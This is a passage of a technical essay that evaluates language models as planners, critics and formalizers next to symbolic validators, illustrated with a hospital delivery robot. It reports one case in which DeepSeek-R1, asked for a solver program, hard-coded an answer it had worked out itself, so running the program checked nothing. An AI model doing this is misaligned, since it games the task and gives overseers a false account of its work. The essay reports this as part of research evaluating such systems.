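### Checking each action

A veto can also apply to single actions, so that a bad first step does not spoil everything built on it. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deliberate Planning in Language Models with Symbolic Representation*, describe a system of this kind called SymPlanner. The language model proposes several next actions, and a symbolic simulator applies each one to the current state *s*:

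next state = *T*(*s*, *a*) if action *a* is valid in *s*, and ⊥ otherwise.

The symbol ⊥ means there is no next state. For each invalid action, the simulator returns an error message and the language model tries again, up to a fixed number of times. The language model then compares the remaining options in pairs, and the system continues from the best few. The simulator thus determines which actions are possible, and the language model chooses among them.

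With GPT-4.1, SymPlanner solved 54% of 120 Blocks World problems, compared with 25% for the best of four other methods. Success fell to 21% when Xiong and colleagues removed the correction of invalid actions, and to 47% when they removed the symbolic state. The symbolic state raised success from 10% to 60% on twelve-step problems, but the version without it did better on four-step problems. There were only 20 problems of each length. The large effect of correction suggests that much of the benefit comes from correcting actions after they are refused. SymPlanner keeps only valid actions but still failed on nearly half the problems, so a sequence of valid actions can easily fail to reach the goal.

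*Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025) describes SCLPlan, a system in which the formal planner supplies actions as well as rejecting them. First, a language model writes the goal in PDDL, and the planner looks for a complete plan. If it finds one, the robot follows it. If not, the language model proposes a single action, and the planner searches for a way to satisfy that action's preconditions. The robot acts at once if they already hold; otherwise the planner adds the missing steps, such as opening a cupboard before the robot takes something out.

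On 134 simulated household tasks, GPT-4o succeeded on 62% alone, 97% with the precondition check, and 98.5% with the full system, in which the formal planner supplied 77% of the actions. On 16 harder tasks, such as cooking an egg without a "cook" action, success rose from 31% to 94%. The planner's complete plans supplied only 6% of the actions in these tasks, the language model supplied 65%, and the precondition check supplied the rest. Under the same rules, the language model therefore had a small role in the first set of tasks but supplied most of the actions in the second. The language model wrote the goal in both sets, so correct steps could still have led to the wrong result.

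A check on actions can be very simple. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses one of about 250 lines of code, with rules such as that a robot must have found an object and have an empty hand before picking anything up. With the check, the share of steps that a household simulator reported as successful rose by 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the planner. The rules have no access to the simulator's reports, so this is independent evidence that they block bad steps. But that share can rise just because fewer bad steps run, without the robot finishing more tasks. On the standard benchmark, SAGE only tied with strong rivals in the goals it completed.

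### How much is left for the language model

Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, measured what a language model contributes when formal components handle most of the task. They used a version of the game Battleship in which a player searches for hidden ships with 40 shots and up to 15 questions, and some of the answers are wrong. They built the player in four layers and had each version play 54 games.

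The first layer tracks where the ships probably are and fires at the most likely square. It won 27 games. The second compares possible shots and questions by simulating their effects, which raised the total to 40 wins without any language model. The third adds a program that revises the strategy when its predictions are wrong. In the fourth, a small language model may write the revision.

Even with the confidence threshold at its most permissive setting, the system called the language model on 4.3% of turns. That version won 29 games, against 31 for the comparison version with revision switched off. In a smaller run of 18 games, the language-model version had won two more games than the comparison version, so the direction of the effect differed between the two runs. Jung and Son describe the 95% intervals for the first two layers as separate, but they overlap slightly (37–63% and 61–84%).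 Moving from the second layer to the third also changed how the player budgets its questions, so the drop from 40 wins is hard to attribute to revision alone.

GPT-5-mini won 42 games when it was called on every turn without any of the formal layers, so the small share of turns does not show that language models are bad at the game. The experiment shows that formal planning can do about as well as that model in one game with fixed, fully known rules. Jung and Son acknowledge that Battleship suits such planning unusually well.

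The study also shows a less visible form of authority, which is deciding when to consult the language model at all. The study's program consults it only if confidence has been low for two turns in a row, there has been no recent revision, and a simulation predicts that a revision would help. Confidence is high when the program's predictions match what it observes. In a hospital, a rule like this would probably never trigger a consultation about the insulin beside the radiator. The robot would reach the trolley as predicted, and the domain model would have no term for the insulin getting warm, so confidence would stay high.

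### The case for allowing no exceptions

Any exception to a veto returns the decision to the component whose errors the check is meant to catch. Suppose a hospital let its robot's language model override the validator whenever the model was at least 95% confident. The safety of plans approved this way would depend on how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy. An override that let the robot pass a paper cup could also send it into a bed that the model had mistaken for a cup.

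An absolute veto also makes approval easy to interpret, because every accepted plan satisfies the same written constraints, whichever model proposed it. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude changes how many problems the loop solves, but not what approval means. If the system instead multiplies scores, a high usefulness score can outweigh a serious warning, so approval doesn't guarantee that a plan satisfies the constraints.

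Supporters of the veto can also argue that wrongly refusing a plan is usually safer than wrongly approving one. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* uses rules that never draw a false conclusion but sometimes miss a true one, and describes the resulting rejections as "efficiency loss only, not correctness". This is reasonable when the system can gather another fact or find another plan, but harder to accept when the patient needs the insulin and the refused plan is the only one.

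### The paper cup in the corridor

In Dispute A, for example, the language model proposes driving round the cup in the first round, and the validator reports that no such action exists. In the second, the language model proposes driving into the corridor, and the validator reports that "corridor clear" does not hold. In the third, the language model proposes picking up the cup, but the problem file doesn't list the cup as an object. Further rounds cannot help, because no sequence of modelled actions reaches the ward.

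The fault reports steer the language model away from the only plan that would work. A stronger language model would do no better, because the problem is in the domain model. When a false rejection follows from the written rules, the critic repeats it every time, whereas an occasional error in the camera program might disappear at the next attempt.

Formal checks do sometimes reject valid plans. Gundawar and colleagues found that the calendar benchmark stored only one correct answer per problem, although some problems had several. Its original code would therefore have rejected valid schedules, so they rewrote it to accept all of them. Bui and colleagues report that a program that checked whether plans reached their goals scored only 8% on reference plans. Used as a hard critic, it would have blocked almost everything. Both teams could recognise the fault because they had good plans to compare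 with, which suggests that designers should test every critic on plans known to work before giving it a veto.

Byrd and colleagues claim that in practice "one loses nothing" by adding their formal components, since the language model can take over wherever the domain model is incomplete. This is true when missing knowledge only stops the planner from finding a plan, but not when the domain model contains a precondition that is too strict, because the language model's action must also satisfy that precondition. In dispute A, SCLPlan would look for a way to clear the corridor and find none. The language model could then propose something else, such as speaking to a person, but the precondition would still forbid driving past the cup.

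Their results also give some reason for caution. On ten tasks with a real robot, the language model alone completed five, and adding only the precondition check raised this to seven. With the check, it completed all five tasks it had failed before, but failed three it had completed alone. With roughly one run per task, those three failures may be due to chance or another component. The full system completed all ten tasks, while the formal planner alone completed three. On the 16 harder simulated tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 11 with the precondition check and 10 with the full system. The average gains are large, but they do not rule out the formal components causing some failures.

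### The trolley beside the radiator

In dispute B, the plan to leave the insulin on the warm trolley passes every check, so the veto does not block it. A language model serving as a soft critic might flag that the insulin will spoil, but LLM-Modulo requires only the hard critics' approval to accept a plan, so the system can still go ahead and ruin the dose.

The loop has one advantage here over a planner that looks for the shortest plan, because the language model proposes first and may well suggest the refrigerator. The validator will accept that plan too, since an extra step does not make it invalid. Among plans that pass all the hard critics, the robot follows the one the language model chose. This helps when the language model has the better judgment, but if it proposes the trolley instead, no hard critic will reject that plan.

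### Writing common sense as critics

Kambhampati and colleagues' reply to dispute B is that the hospital can write the missing common sense as another critic. In their travel-planning system, some critics enforced budgets and others enforced common-sense constraints, such as a varied choice of attractions. A language model, with light human supervision, helped list the kinds of critic the task needed.

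Language models can also write the critics' code. Gundawar and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo each critic's purpose, the available functions and the format of a plan. After small corrections to syntax and function calls, the generated critics performed as well as the benchmark's own. This is good evidence that critics can take little work to produce, although somebody still has to check that the code implements the intended rule.

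The experiment had an advantage the hospital lacks, because the benchmark's creators had already decided which constraints counted and written code for them. Gundawar and colleagues could see whether a new critic matched the old one. They did not test whether a language model would find an important constraint the creators had missed.

A short critic could handle the insulin case by looking up each medicine in a table of permitted storage places and rejecting any plan that leaves it elsewhere. It would stop the delivery to the trolley without having to model how heat spreads. A language model asked in advance how hospitals store medicines would very likely mention refrigeration, and a pharmacist could review the table before the robot used it. The reply therefore works for constraints that a person or the language model can name beforehand, but not for a danger that nobody thinks of until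 the robot is already at the trolley.

The new critic would also reject the trolley when a nurse is waiting there to give the dose at once. The hospital could add an exception for this case, but the system would then need information about who is waiting and why, and the critic would again face McCarthy's qualification problem. Common-sense rules usually have exceptions, but a hard critic allows only those someone has written down. The travel critic has the same difficulty with a family that wants to spend every day at the same beach.

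These refusals add up as the list of critics grows. If each critic wrongly rejects a fraction *r* of good plans, and their errors are independent, then *n* critics together reject

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

of them. Ten critics that are each wrong about 3% of good plans would reject 26%. The loop can recover from some of these rejections by finding another good plan, but a hospital that adds a critic after every incident will gradually leave its robot with fewer ways to deliver anything.

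## Whether language models can judge plans

LLM-Modulo bars language models from acting as hard critics because their verdicts are sometimes wrong. The strength of this objection depends on how often a language model approves a bad plan or rejects a good one. Researchers have measured these errors several times since 2023, and the results have improved a great deal. Most of the improvement is in checking plans against a domain model, which a validator can already do. There is much less evidence on whether a language model can notice that the domain model itself is wrong.

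### GPT-4's verdicts in 2023

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 both propose and judge plans for 100 Blocks World problems, in a loop like LLM-Modulo's. GPT-4 judged the plans from a plain-English description of the domain, without worked examples. The loop stopped when GPT-4 approved a plan or after 15 rounds, and the researchers then checked the last plan for each problem with VAL.

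| GPT-4's verdict | Valid plans | Invalid plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 54 | 38 | 92 |
| Rejected | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

GPT-4 approved 54 of the 55 valid plans, but it also approved 38 of the 45 invalid ones (84%). Its approval therefore barely raised the chance that a plan was valid, from 55% to 59%. Its rejections were more informative, since seven of the eight plans it rejected were invalid.

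The same calculation works for any critic. Let *b* be the share of plans that are valid, *t* the share of valid plans that the critic approves, and *f* its false-approval rate, the share of invalid plans that it approves. Then

share of approvals that are right = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Here *b* is 0.55, *t* is 0.98 and *f* is 0.84, which gives 0.59. When *t* and *f* are close, the result is close to *b*, so the critic's approval adds little information.

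The results partly support using GPT-4 to object to plans but not to approve them. Seven of the eight plans it rejected were invalid, and eight plans picked at random from the 100 would include at least seven invalid ones only about 1.5% of the time. But eight rejections are too few to show how reliable its objections were. The 95% confidence interval for the share that were correct runs from 47% to almost 100%. GPT-4 also objected to only seven of the 45 invalid plans, so a system that relied on its objections would have let the other 38 through.

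The table covers only the last plan for each problem, so it leaves out most of GPT-4's rejections. The loop took 3.48 rounds on average, so GPT-4 must have judged about 348 plans and rejected about 256 of them. Only eight of those rejections are checked against VAL's verdict in the table. If nine-tenths of all the rejections were right, GPT-4 rejected about 230 invalid plans and approved 38, a false-approval rate of 14% per plan. The 84% figure is so high partly because the loop ends at the first approval, so an invalid final plan is nearly always one that GPT-4 approved.

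The loop's final plan is the one that matters to someone who has to use it, and it was valid for 55% of the problems. GPT-4 alone produced a valid plan for 40% in a single attempt, and the same loop with VAL as the judge did so for 88%.

### Verifying, criticising and using criticism

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) divided self-criticism into deciding whether an answer is right, explaining what is wrong with it, and using the explanation to produce a better one. They tested GPT-4 on planning problems from Blocks World and its version with misleading names, and on two kinds of puzzle. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match.

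The first four columns below count the verdicts on answers that the researchers had classified as correct or incorrect with a sound checker. The last two columns are calculated from those counts.

| Task | Answers judged | Share valid | Invalid ones approved | Valid ones rejected | Approvals that were right | Rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 4,100 | 25% | 10% | 21% | 72% | 93% |
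| Graph colouring | 500 | 24% | 7% | 96% | 17% | 76% |
| Blocks World | 500 | 31% | 19% | 15% | 67% | 92% |
| Misleading names | 500 | 21% | 0.5% | 97% | 60% | 80% |

The Blocks World row calls for some caution because its error counts imply that 82% of verdicts were right, while Stechly and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of 72%.

The evidence that GPT-4 was better at objecting than approving is mixed. In the Game of 24 and Blocks World, more than 90% of its rejections were right, compared with about 70% of its approvals. The other two tasks count against the idea, because GPT-4 rejected nearly everything, including almost all the valid answers. In graph colouring, 76% of its rejections were right, but 76% of all the answers were wrong, so a rejection gave no information about whether an answer was valid. A program that rejected every colouring would have been right more often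 than GPT-4.

How reliable a critic's objections are also depends on what share of the plans it receives are valid. In the Blocks World row, GPT-4 approved 85% of valid plans and 19% of invalid ones. Since 31% of the plans were valid, 92% of its rejections and 67% of its approvals were right. If a better proposer raised the share of valid plans to 80% and GPT-4's error rates stayed the same, 95% of its approvals would be right, but only 57% of its rejections. A designer who replaces the proposer therefore has to measure the critic again.

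Repeated attempts make a false-approval rate matter more. If a proposer offers *k* invalid plans in a row, and the critic's verdicts are independent of one another, the chance that it approves at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If a critic approves 19% of the bad plans it sees (*f* = 19%), the chance of at least one false approval is 64% after five bad plans and about 95% after fifteen. Each extra round on a hard problem therefore gives an unreliable critic another chance to approve a bad plan. A sound validator has an *f* of zero, so extra rounds can only help.

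GPT-4's explanations also contained errors. In graph colouring, it cited links that did not exist, misreported colours and often missed the real clash. In the planning tasks, it was frequently wrong about whether an action's preconditions held. When Stechly and colleagues gave it only expressions that equalled 24, it calculated the value correctly for 81.6% of them but labelled 79.1% as correct. So it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

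The effects on the whole loop varied with the task. In graph colouring, GPT-4 solved 16% of problems in a single attempt but only 2% when it judged its own answers in a loop, because it kept rejecting good colourings and replacing them with worse ones. With a sound checker that named the first error, the loop solved 37%. Making 15 fresh attempts at the unchanged prompt and having the sound checker pick out any correct answer solved 40%, so naming the errors evidently added nothing there. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of such loops comes from having many guesses and a sound checker.

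Their Blocks World results fit that conclusion less well. GPT-4 solved 60% of problems when the feedback only marked a plan as wrong, 87% when the feedback named the first faulty step, and 68% with fifteen fresh attempts. Accurate criticism can help a model that proposes plans, at least on some tasks, so the poor quality of GPT-4's own explanations probably did hurt its performance.

### Checking one action at a time

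Google DeepMind published the main contrary evidence in December 2025, though it used models from October 2024. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, changed what the model must write before it gives a verdict. Their loop works like this:

1. The language model receives the domain model in PDDL, some solved examples (usually 16) and a new problem, and writes a plan.
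2. The same model receives the domain model, the problem and its own plan. For each action in turn, it copies out the preconditions, checks whether they hold, and writes down the state that results.
3. It gives one of three verdicts: the plan is correct, the plan is wrong, or the plan does not reach the goal.
4. If the verdict is "correct", the loop ends. Otherwise the plan and the criticism go into the next prompt, and the model tries again, up to ten times.

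Step 2 is a validator's procedure written out in text. In one published example, the model correctly rejects three plans because each tries to lift a block that the action cannot lift, and it correctly approves a fourth. But while checking the fourth, it lists block 3 as both clear and not clear. The contradiction happens to do no harm. A validator represents a false fact by leaving it out of the state, so it could not produce this contradiction.

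The table gives the share of problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro solved in one attempt, with its own criticism, and with a true validator in place of the criticism.

| Task | One attempt | Own criticism | True validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Blocks World, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Misleading names | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
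| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

In Mini-grid, a robot collects keys and moves between rooms. The hard Logistics problems have up to four cities and eight packages. For small Blocks World problems and those with misleading names, the model judged each plan five times, and the majority verdict was final. Without voting, it solved 85.5% of the small problems and 35.2% of those with misleading names.

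Self-criticism improved results on every task, achieving about 95% of the gain that a true validator made possible on small Blocks World problems and about 70% on hard Logistics problems. On small Blocks World problems, it also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o's from 42.8% to 64.2%. But the smaller Gemma 2 improved only a little in Logistics and not at all in Blocks World.

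Extra attempts alone cannot explain the gains. Bohnet and colleagues weakened the critic's instructions step by step on 1,000 Blocks World problems. With the full instructions, success rose from 56% on the first attempt to 80% at the end of the loop. Removing the domain model from the critic's prompt reduced the final figure to 74%, and also removing the three-part instruction for each action reduced it to 64%. When the prompt asked the critic only to think through the plan and give a verdict, final success was only 57.5%. That version used 3,400 calls to the model instead of about 6,100 because the model approved plans sooner, although nearly half of its first plans were wrong.

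The old prompts also gave poor results with a newer model. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged plans using the prompts from the GPT-4 experiments, which were written in ordinary English, success went from 18.5% to 19.2%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the final figure to 29.7%, and also giving the problems in PDDL raised it to 65%. The negative findings of 2023 and 2024 were therefore partly due to how researchers had prompted the models.

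### False approvals that remain

The errors still lean toward false approval, as they did in 2023. Bohnet and colleagues plotted them round by round and found that false approvals were the most common kind and accumulated over the loop, while false rejections were very rare.

On Blocks World problems with up to seven blocks, the loop with a true validator left 7.3% of problems unsolved, and the validator would have marked all of those plans as invalid. When the model criticized its own plans instead, 20.5% of the final plans were wrong. Since false approvals were the most common error, the model had probably marked most of these plans as correct, so a user would see the same verdict on them as on good plans.

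Voting reduces such errors. In the experiment on 1,000 problems, five votes per plan raised the success rate from 79.7% to 84.6%. Two votes did almost as well, at 84.5%, because a tie counted as a rejection, so both had to approve the plan. If a single check wrongly approves 20% of bad plans and the checks err independently, requiring two approvals lets through only 4%. Checks by the same model are unlikely to be that independent, and more votes won't help if the model misreads a precondition the same way each time.

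Bohnet and colleagues argue that most planning tasks of interest have no perfect checker, so a language model that can criticise its own plans is worth having. That is a fair reason to study the method, but the strongest results come from prompts that contain a complete domain model in PDDL, and anyone who has one can use VAL to check the plans. No validator exists for tasks such as planning a trip from a written request, where the language model would have to work out the preconditions itself. The tests in ordinary English, where results rose from 20.3% to 29.7% in the better case, are closer to that situation, although they too used Blocks World.

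A validator also contributed slightly to the 89.3% result. The critic's prompt included eight worked examples of criticism, and the researchers made sure their verdicts agreed with a validator. Most of the other results came from prompts without such examples, and leaving the examples out hardly changed the outcome in Blocks World.

### Skill at finding plans

Language models have since become much better at producing plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while the best classical planner solved 234. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the tasks with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner, Gemini still solved 231. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152, and the older GPT-4.1 fell from 20 to none.

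Some of this success may come from memory, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning identified the original puzzle in four of the eight domains despite the random names. But in the other four it lost only seven tasks in total. Its success also varied by domain. It solved all 45 tasks in a domain about collecting spanners but only 16 of 45 in one about planetary rovers, where a standard planner solved 34.

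These results give some reason to expect language models to be better at checking plans. A validator mostly tracks the state from step to step. Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and a model that often lost track of the state could not have written them. If errors at each step are independent, a model must get about 99.65% of steps right to have a 50% chance of writing a valid 200-step plan.

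Still, the models in the experiment only wrote plans, one per task, and VAL checked them. The share of tasks solved therefore doesn't measure how well a model checks plans written by others. A model that solves 68% of tasks might approve nearly all the bad plans it sees or hardly any of them.

Checking a plan can also be harder than proposing one, because a proposer can choose a plan that is easy to follow. In Blocks World, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table first and then built the required stacks, which makes the state simple to track. A checker has to follow whatever plan it receives, however complicated, and an invalid plan may differ from a valid one in only one of 200 steps.

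Success in familiar domains may not carry over to new ones either. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a small language model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 40,000 examples from ten domains. It produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains but for none of 500 problems in two others. Corrêa and colleagues tested much larger models, whose prompts contained worked examples only from other domains. But a hospital's domain model will be unlike anything in a planning competition, so the hospital should test any language model on its own plans.

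### Newer models as validators

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures plan validation and seven other planning skills in open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its benchmark has 130 questions for each skill. The highest reported score for plan validation with ordinary step-by-step reasoning was 93.1%, by Qwen3.5-27B. Letting the model keep notes on earlier attempts raised this to 96.2%.

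This is a large improvement on GPT-4, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. An accuracy of 93.1% means the model made nine mistakes in 130 questions, but it doesn't show how many were false approvals and how many were false rejections. Suppose half the plans were faulty. If all nine mistakes were false approvals, the model approved 14% of the faulty plans. If all nine were false rejections, it approved none of them. A designer deciding whether the model's approval is enough to start a robot needs to know how many of the mistakes were false approvals.

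The form of the question also affects the score. Across the models and settings tested, accuracy on plan validation averaged 45.5% when the model had to write out an answer and about 26 percentage points higher on yes-or-no questions. Guessing gets about half of balanced yes-or-no questions right, so part of that difference is probably luck.

Huang and colleagues also looked at which skills go together. They modelled the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly as

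*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ₁ − *b*ⱼ₁) × σ(θᵢ₂ − *b*ⱼ₂),

where the θs are two abilities of the model, the *b*s are the corresponding difficulties of the question, and σ turns each difference into a number between 0 and 1. Because the two factors multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. The first ability covers local questions, such as what state follows an action and whether a plan is valid. It grew with model size and with step-by-step reasoning. The second covers questions about everything that could ever happen, such as whether any sequence of actions leads to a given state, and it hardly grew at all.

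A critic needs to check both plans and reports that no plan exists, because a formal planner can return either. Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 93.1% of the plan-validation questions but only 56.9% of those about whether a state is reachable. It scored 6.9% on questions about which actions can ever become possible. So a language model that checks the planner's plans well may do badly at checking the planner's claim, in dispute A, that the robot cannot reach the ward.

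The model was also easy to mislead. When the researchers gave it a complete and correct list of reachable states, its accuracy on the reachability questions rose by at least about 13 points. When they gave it an altered list that supported the wrong answer, its accuracy fell by 22.8 points, to 35.8%. A critic that receives a mistaken explanation along with a plan may therefore do worse than one that receives only the plan.

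Having the model write a program to find the answer lowered accuracy on plan validation from 93.1% to 55.4%. On the reachability questions, most failures came from errors in the model's program, such as misdescribing the problem and then exploring the wrong set of states. Whenever the program explored the states correctly, the answer was right.

In another test, Huang and colleagues showed the Qwen3.5 models candidate answers and compared their stated verdicts with their internal activity. The verdicts were right 50% of the time on average, while a simple program that read the internal activity was right 66% of the time. In 32% of cases, the program was right and the stated verdict was wrong. The average includes very small models, so it is weak evidence about the best ones. Still, the results suggest that a model can give a poor verdict because it fails to express information it already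 holds, which might be part of the reason better instructions helped Gemini so much.

The largest model in these tests had 27 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues did not test the strongest proprietary systems, which may well do better. But for a plan written in PDDL, even a model with 99% accuracy would be a poor substitute for a validator. The validator is faster and costs less to run, and its errors come from bugs that engineers can find and fix.

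### Noticing that the domain model is wrong

The domain model is the standard of correctness in all these experiments. In dispute B, a critic that checked every precondition without error would approve the delivery to the warm trolley, just as the validator does. Google DeepMind's instructions make this outcome more likely because they have the language model take the preconditions from the domain model, which has no condition about heat. A language model that follows them closely has less reason to mention the radiator.

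In dispute B, the hospital needs a critic that can detect an error in the domain model. No validator can do this, so the alternatives to a language model are much weaker there. A preliminary experiment in *TEXT2WORLD* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether a language model can detect such errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote domain models from short descriptions. Human annotators and a language model then independently examined these domain models for errors in meaning, such as an unlocking action that does not require holding the key.

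The language model's verdicts were right 55.0% of the time. It caught 45.0% of the faulty domain models, and 56.2% of its alarms were justified. Its agreement with the human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.10. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance. A value of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With half the verdicts expected to match by luck, agreement of 55% gives (0.55 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.10.

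The experiment was probably small. The reported percentages would fit a sample of 40 domain models, half of them faulty, with the language model catching nine of the 20 faulty ones and wrongly flagging seven of the other 20. With a sample that small, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and language models have improved so much at checking plans since then that 55% is an unreliable estimate for current models. The figure also comes from a single prompt, and the wording of the prompt made an enormous difference in Google DeepMind's experiments.

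The task also differed from dispute B in that the language model had to read a whole domain model and compare it with a description. Spotting a missing condition is hard because nothing in the text points to it. A critic given a specific plan has more to go on, since ordinary knowledge about medicines applies to a step like "leave the insulin on the trolley beside the radiator". Hu and colleagues did not test this, but a language model would probably object to that plan more often than it would notice, on reading the domain model, that it has no term for temperature.

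Such a critic could also raise many false alarms. Every domain model leaves things out, as McCarthy's bridge and sea monster show, and a language model can always name another omission. The paper cup might hide a puddle, the trolley might roll, or the nurse might be called away. The hospital needs to know how often such objections concern something that would spoil the delivery. To find out, it could delete known conditions from a working domain model, such as the rule that the robot must hold an object before putting it down, and ask the critic about plans that violate them. It should also include plans from the complete model to see how often the critic objects to deliveries that nurses consider fine.

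That test would cover only conditions that somebody has already thought of. For the others, the closest substitute is a record of real deliveries that went wrong even though their plans passed the validator. A hospital with a careful domain model would collect these cases slowly, and it would need many of them to distinguish a critic that catches half from one that catches nearly all.

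## When the language model wrote the formal specification

So far, an engineer has written the hospital's domain model, and the language model has only proposed or judged plans. In many systems, the language model also writes the formal description. *LASP* (2024), a survey, describes an early example, LLM+P (2023), in which a language model turns a written description of a planning problem into a PDDL file and the classical planner Fast Downward searches for a plan. In other systems, the language model also writes the domain model, or it writes constraints or program code for another kind of solver. Researchers call a language model in this role a formalizer.

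The language model writes a short description of the problem and the solver does the long search, which seems to give each component the work it does best. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, point out that a problem with *n* unknowns, each with *d* possible values, can require a search through *d*ⁿ combinations, while its description grows only in proportion to *n* + *d*.

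When the language model wrote the formal specification, the planner's verdict is only as authoritative as the model's translation of the task. A sound planner guarantees that its plan is correct according to the specification, but that specification came from the model whose mistakes the planner was supposed to catch.

### Two outputs of the same model

Suppose the hospital's language model writes the problem file in dispute A from a description of the corridor. The description mentions a paper cup, so the model leaves out the fact "corridor clear", and the planner reports that no plan exists. Someone then asks the same model what the robot should do, and it suggests driving round the cup. The language model has contradicted itself, treating the cup as an obstacle in the problem file and as harmless in its answer, even though the dispute appears to be between the model and the planner. A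 hard veto would give final authority to the problem file, although nobody has any reason to trust it more than the answer.

Agreement between the components also means less than it seems to. If a nurse's request includes "keep it cold" and the language model omits this from the goal, it may well omit it from the plan too. The validator would then approve the plan because the two errors match.

Some designs make the two outputs depend on each other directly. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes a system of several language-model agents. When planning fails, one agent outlines a solution in ordinary language to guide other agents as they rewrite the PDDL. A plan generated from the new PDDL is partly derived from the outline, so it is weak evidence that the outline was right.

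Amonkar and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, for a program that would work out a travel itinerary. In one extreme case, the model worked out the itinerary in its own reasoning and wrote a program that contained the finished answer, with no constraints or search, so running it could not check the answer. The researchers also classified 160 pieces of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's were mainly about writing code. In many of the others, the model tried to solve the problem itself, although it usually still wrote out the constraints afterwards.

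### Errors with and without a message

Some translation errors, such as a missing bracket or an action that uses an undefined term, cause the planner to reject the file with an error message that usually identifies the fault.

A file can also be well formed but unsolvable. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a recipe in which step 3 had to come before step 1. GPT-5-mini wrote that condition correctly, then added another requiring step 1 to come before step 3. Neither step could start, so the planner returned no plan. A missing plan shows that something is wrong, but not whether the translation was bad or the request was impossible.

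The worst case is a specification that is solvable but wrong, because the planner returns a plan, the validator approves it, and no error message appears.

Such silent failures are common. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) sorted the first-attempt failures of language models on several kinds of translation. Two models translated 300 problems from Planetarium, a benchmark for turning text into PDDL. Every failed file could be read and evaluated without an error but differed in meaning from the reference file. The finding held after the researchers excluded 116 results from faulty test items. In constraint problems, 39.1% of the failures reached a solver outcome with the wrong constraints. These figures are shares of the failures, so they do not show how often translations fail.

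The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on the Planetarium benchmark, more than 96% of language-model translations had correct syntax, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. The benchmark first appeared in 2024, and newer models probably do better, but the gap still shows that correct syntax is poor evidence of correct meaning.

### Missing links in a schedule

Zhang and colleagues measured what is lost when a language model translates a written task into a formal specification. They randomly generated 600 networks of 5 to 100 actions, with links showing which actions had to finish before others could start. Gemini 3 Flash then gave the actions realistic names and durations, which turned each network into a written task. The goal of each task was to finish all the actions in the shortest time, running them in parallel where possible.

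Four language models attempted each task in three ways. They wrote a schedule directly, wrote a file for a planner in PDDL 2.1 (a version of PDDL that supports action durations), and listed the actions, durations and dependencies for CP-SAT, a constraint solver. A plan counted as correct if it respected every dependency and took the shortest possible time. The table gives averages over the four models.

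| Measure | Direct schedule | PDDL 2.1 | CP-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plans | 39.29% | 5.17% | 94.20% |
| Right total time | 40.79% | 45.04% | 98.25% |
| Right number of actions | 61.29% | 99.08% | 100.00% |
| Required dependencies included | 61.14% | 10.35% | 99.16% |

Nearly all the PDDL files have the right number of actions, but a file can have every action and still lack part of a dependency, because PDDL splits each dependency across several pieces of text. If step 2 must come before step 4, the file needs a fact for "step 2 done", an effect of step 2 that adds it, and a precondition of step 4 that requires it. The goal must also mention the steps that have to happen. If one piece is missing, the planner can often still find a plan, but one that starts step 4 too early or leaves out step 2. In the CP-SAT format, the same dependency is one entry in a list.

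The 10.35% figure probably makes the PDDL look worse than it was. In the ten-action tasks, the PDDL files included only 11.9% of the dependencies by this measure, yet they gave the right total time in 71.5% of cases. The longest chain of actions in those tasks used more than half of the dependencies on average, and a plan made from a file without those links would normally finish too early. The measure therefore seems to have missed dependencies that the files expressed in other terms. Similarly, one published goal was counted as incomplete although it lists every step as done, under a different name. Solvable files with missing actions are a real danger, but how often they occur is uncertain.

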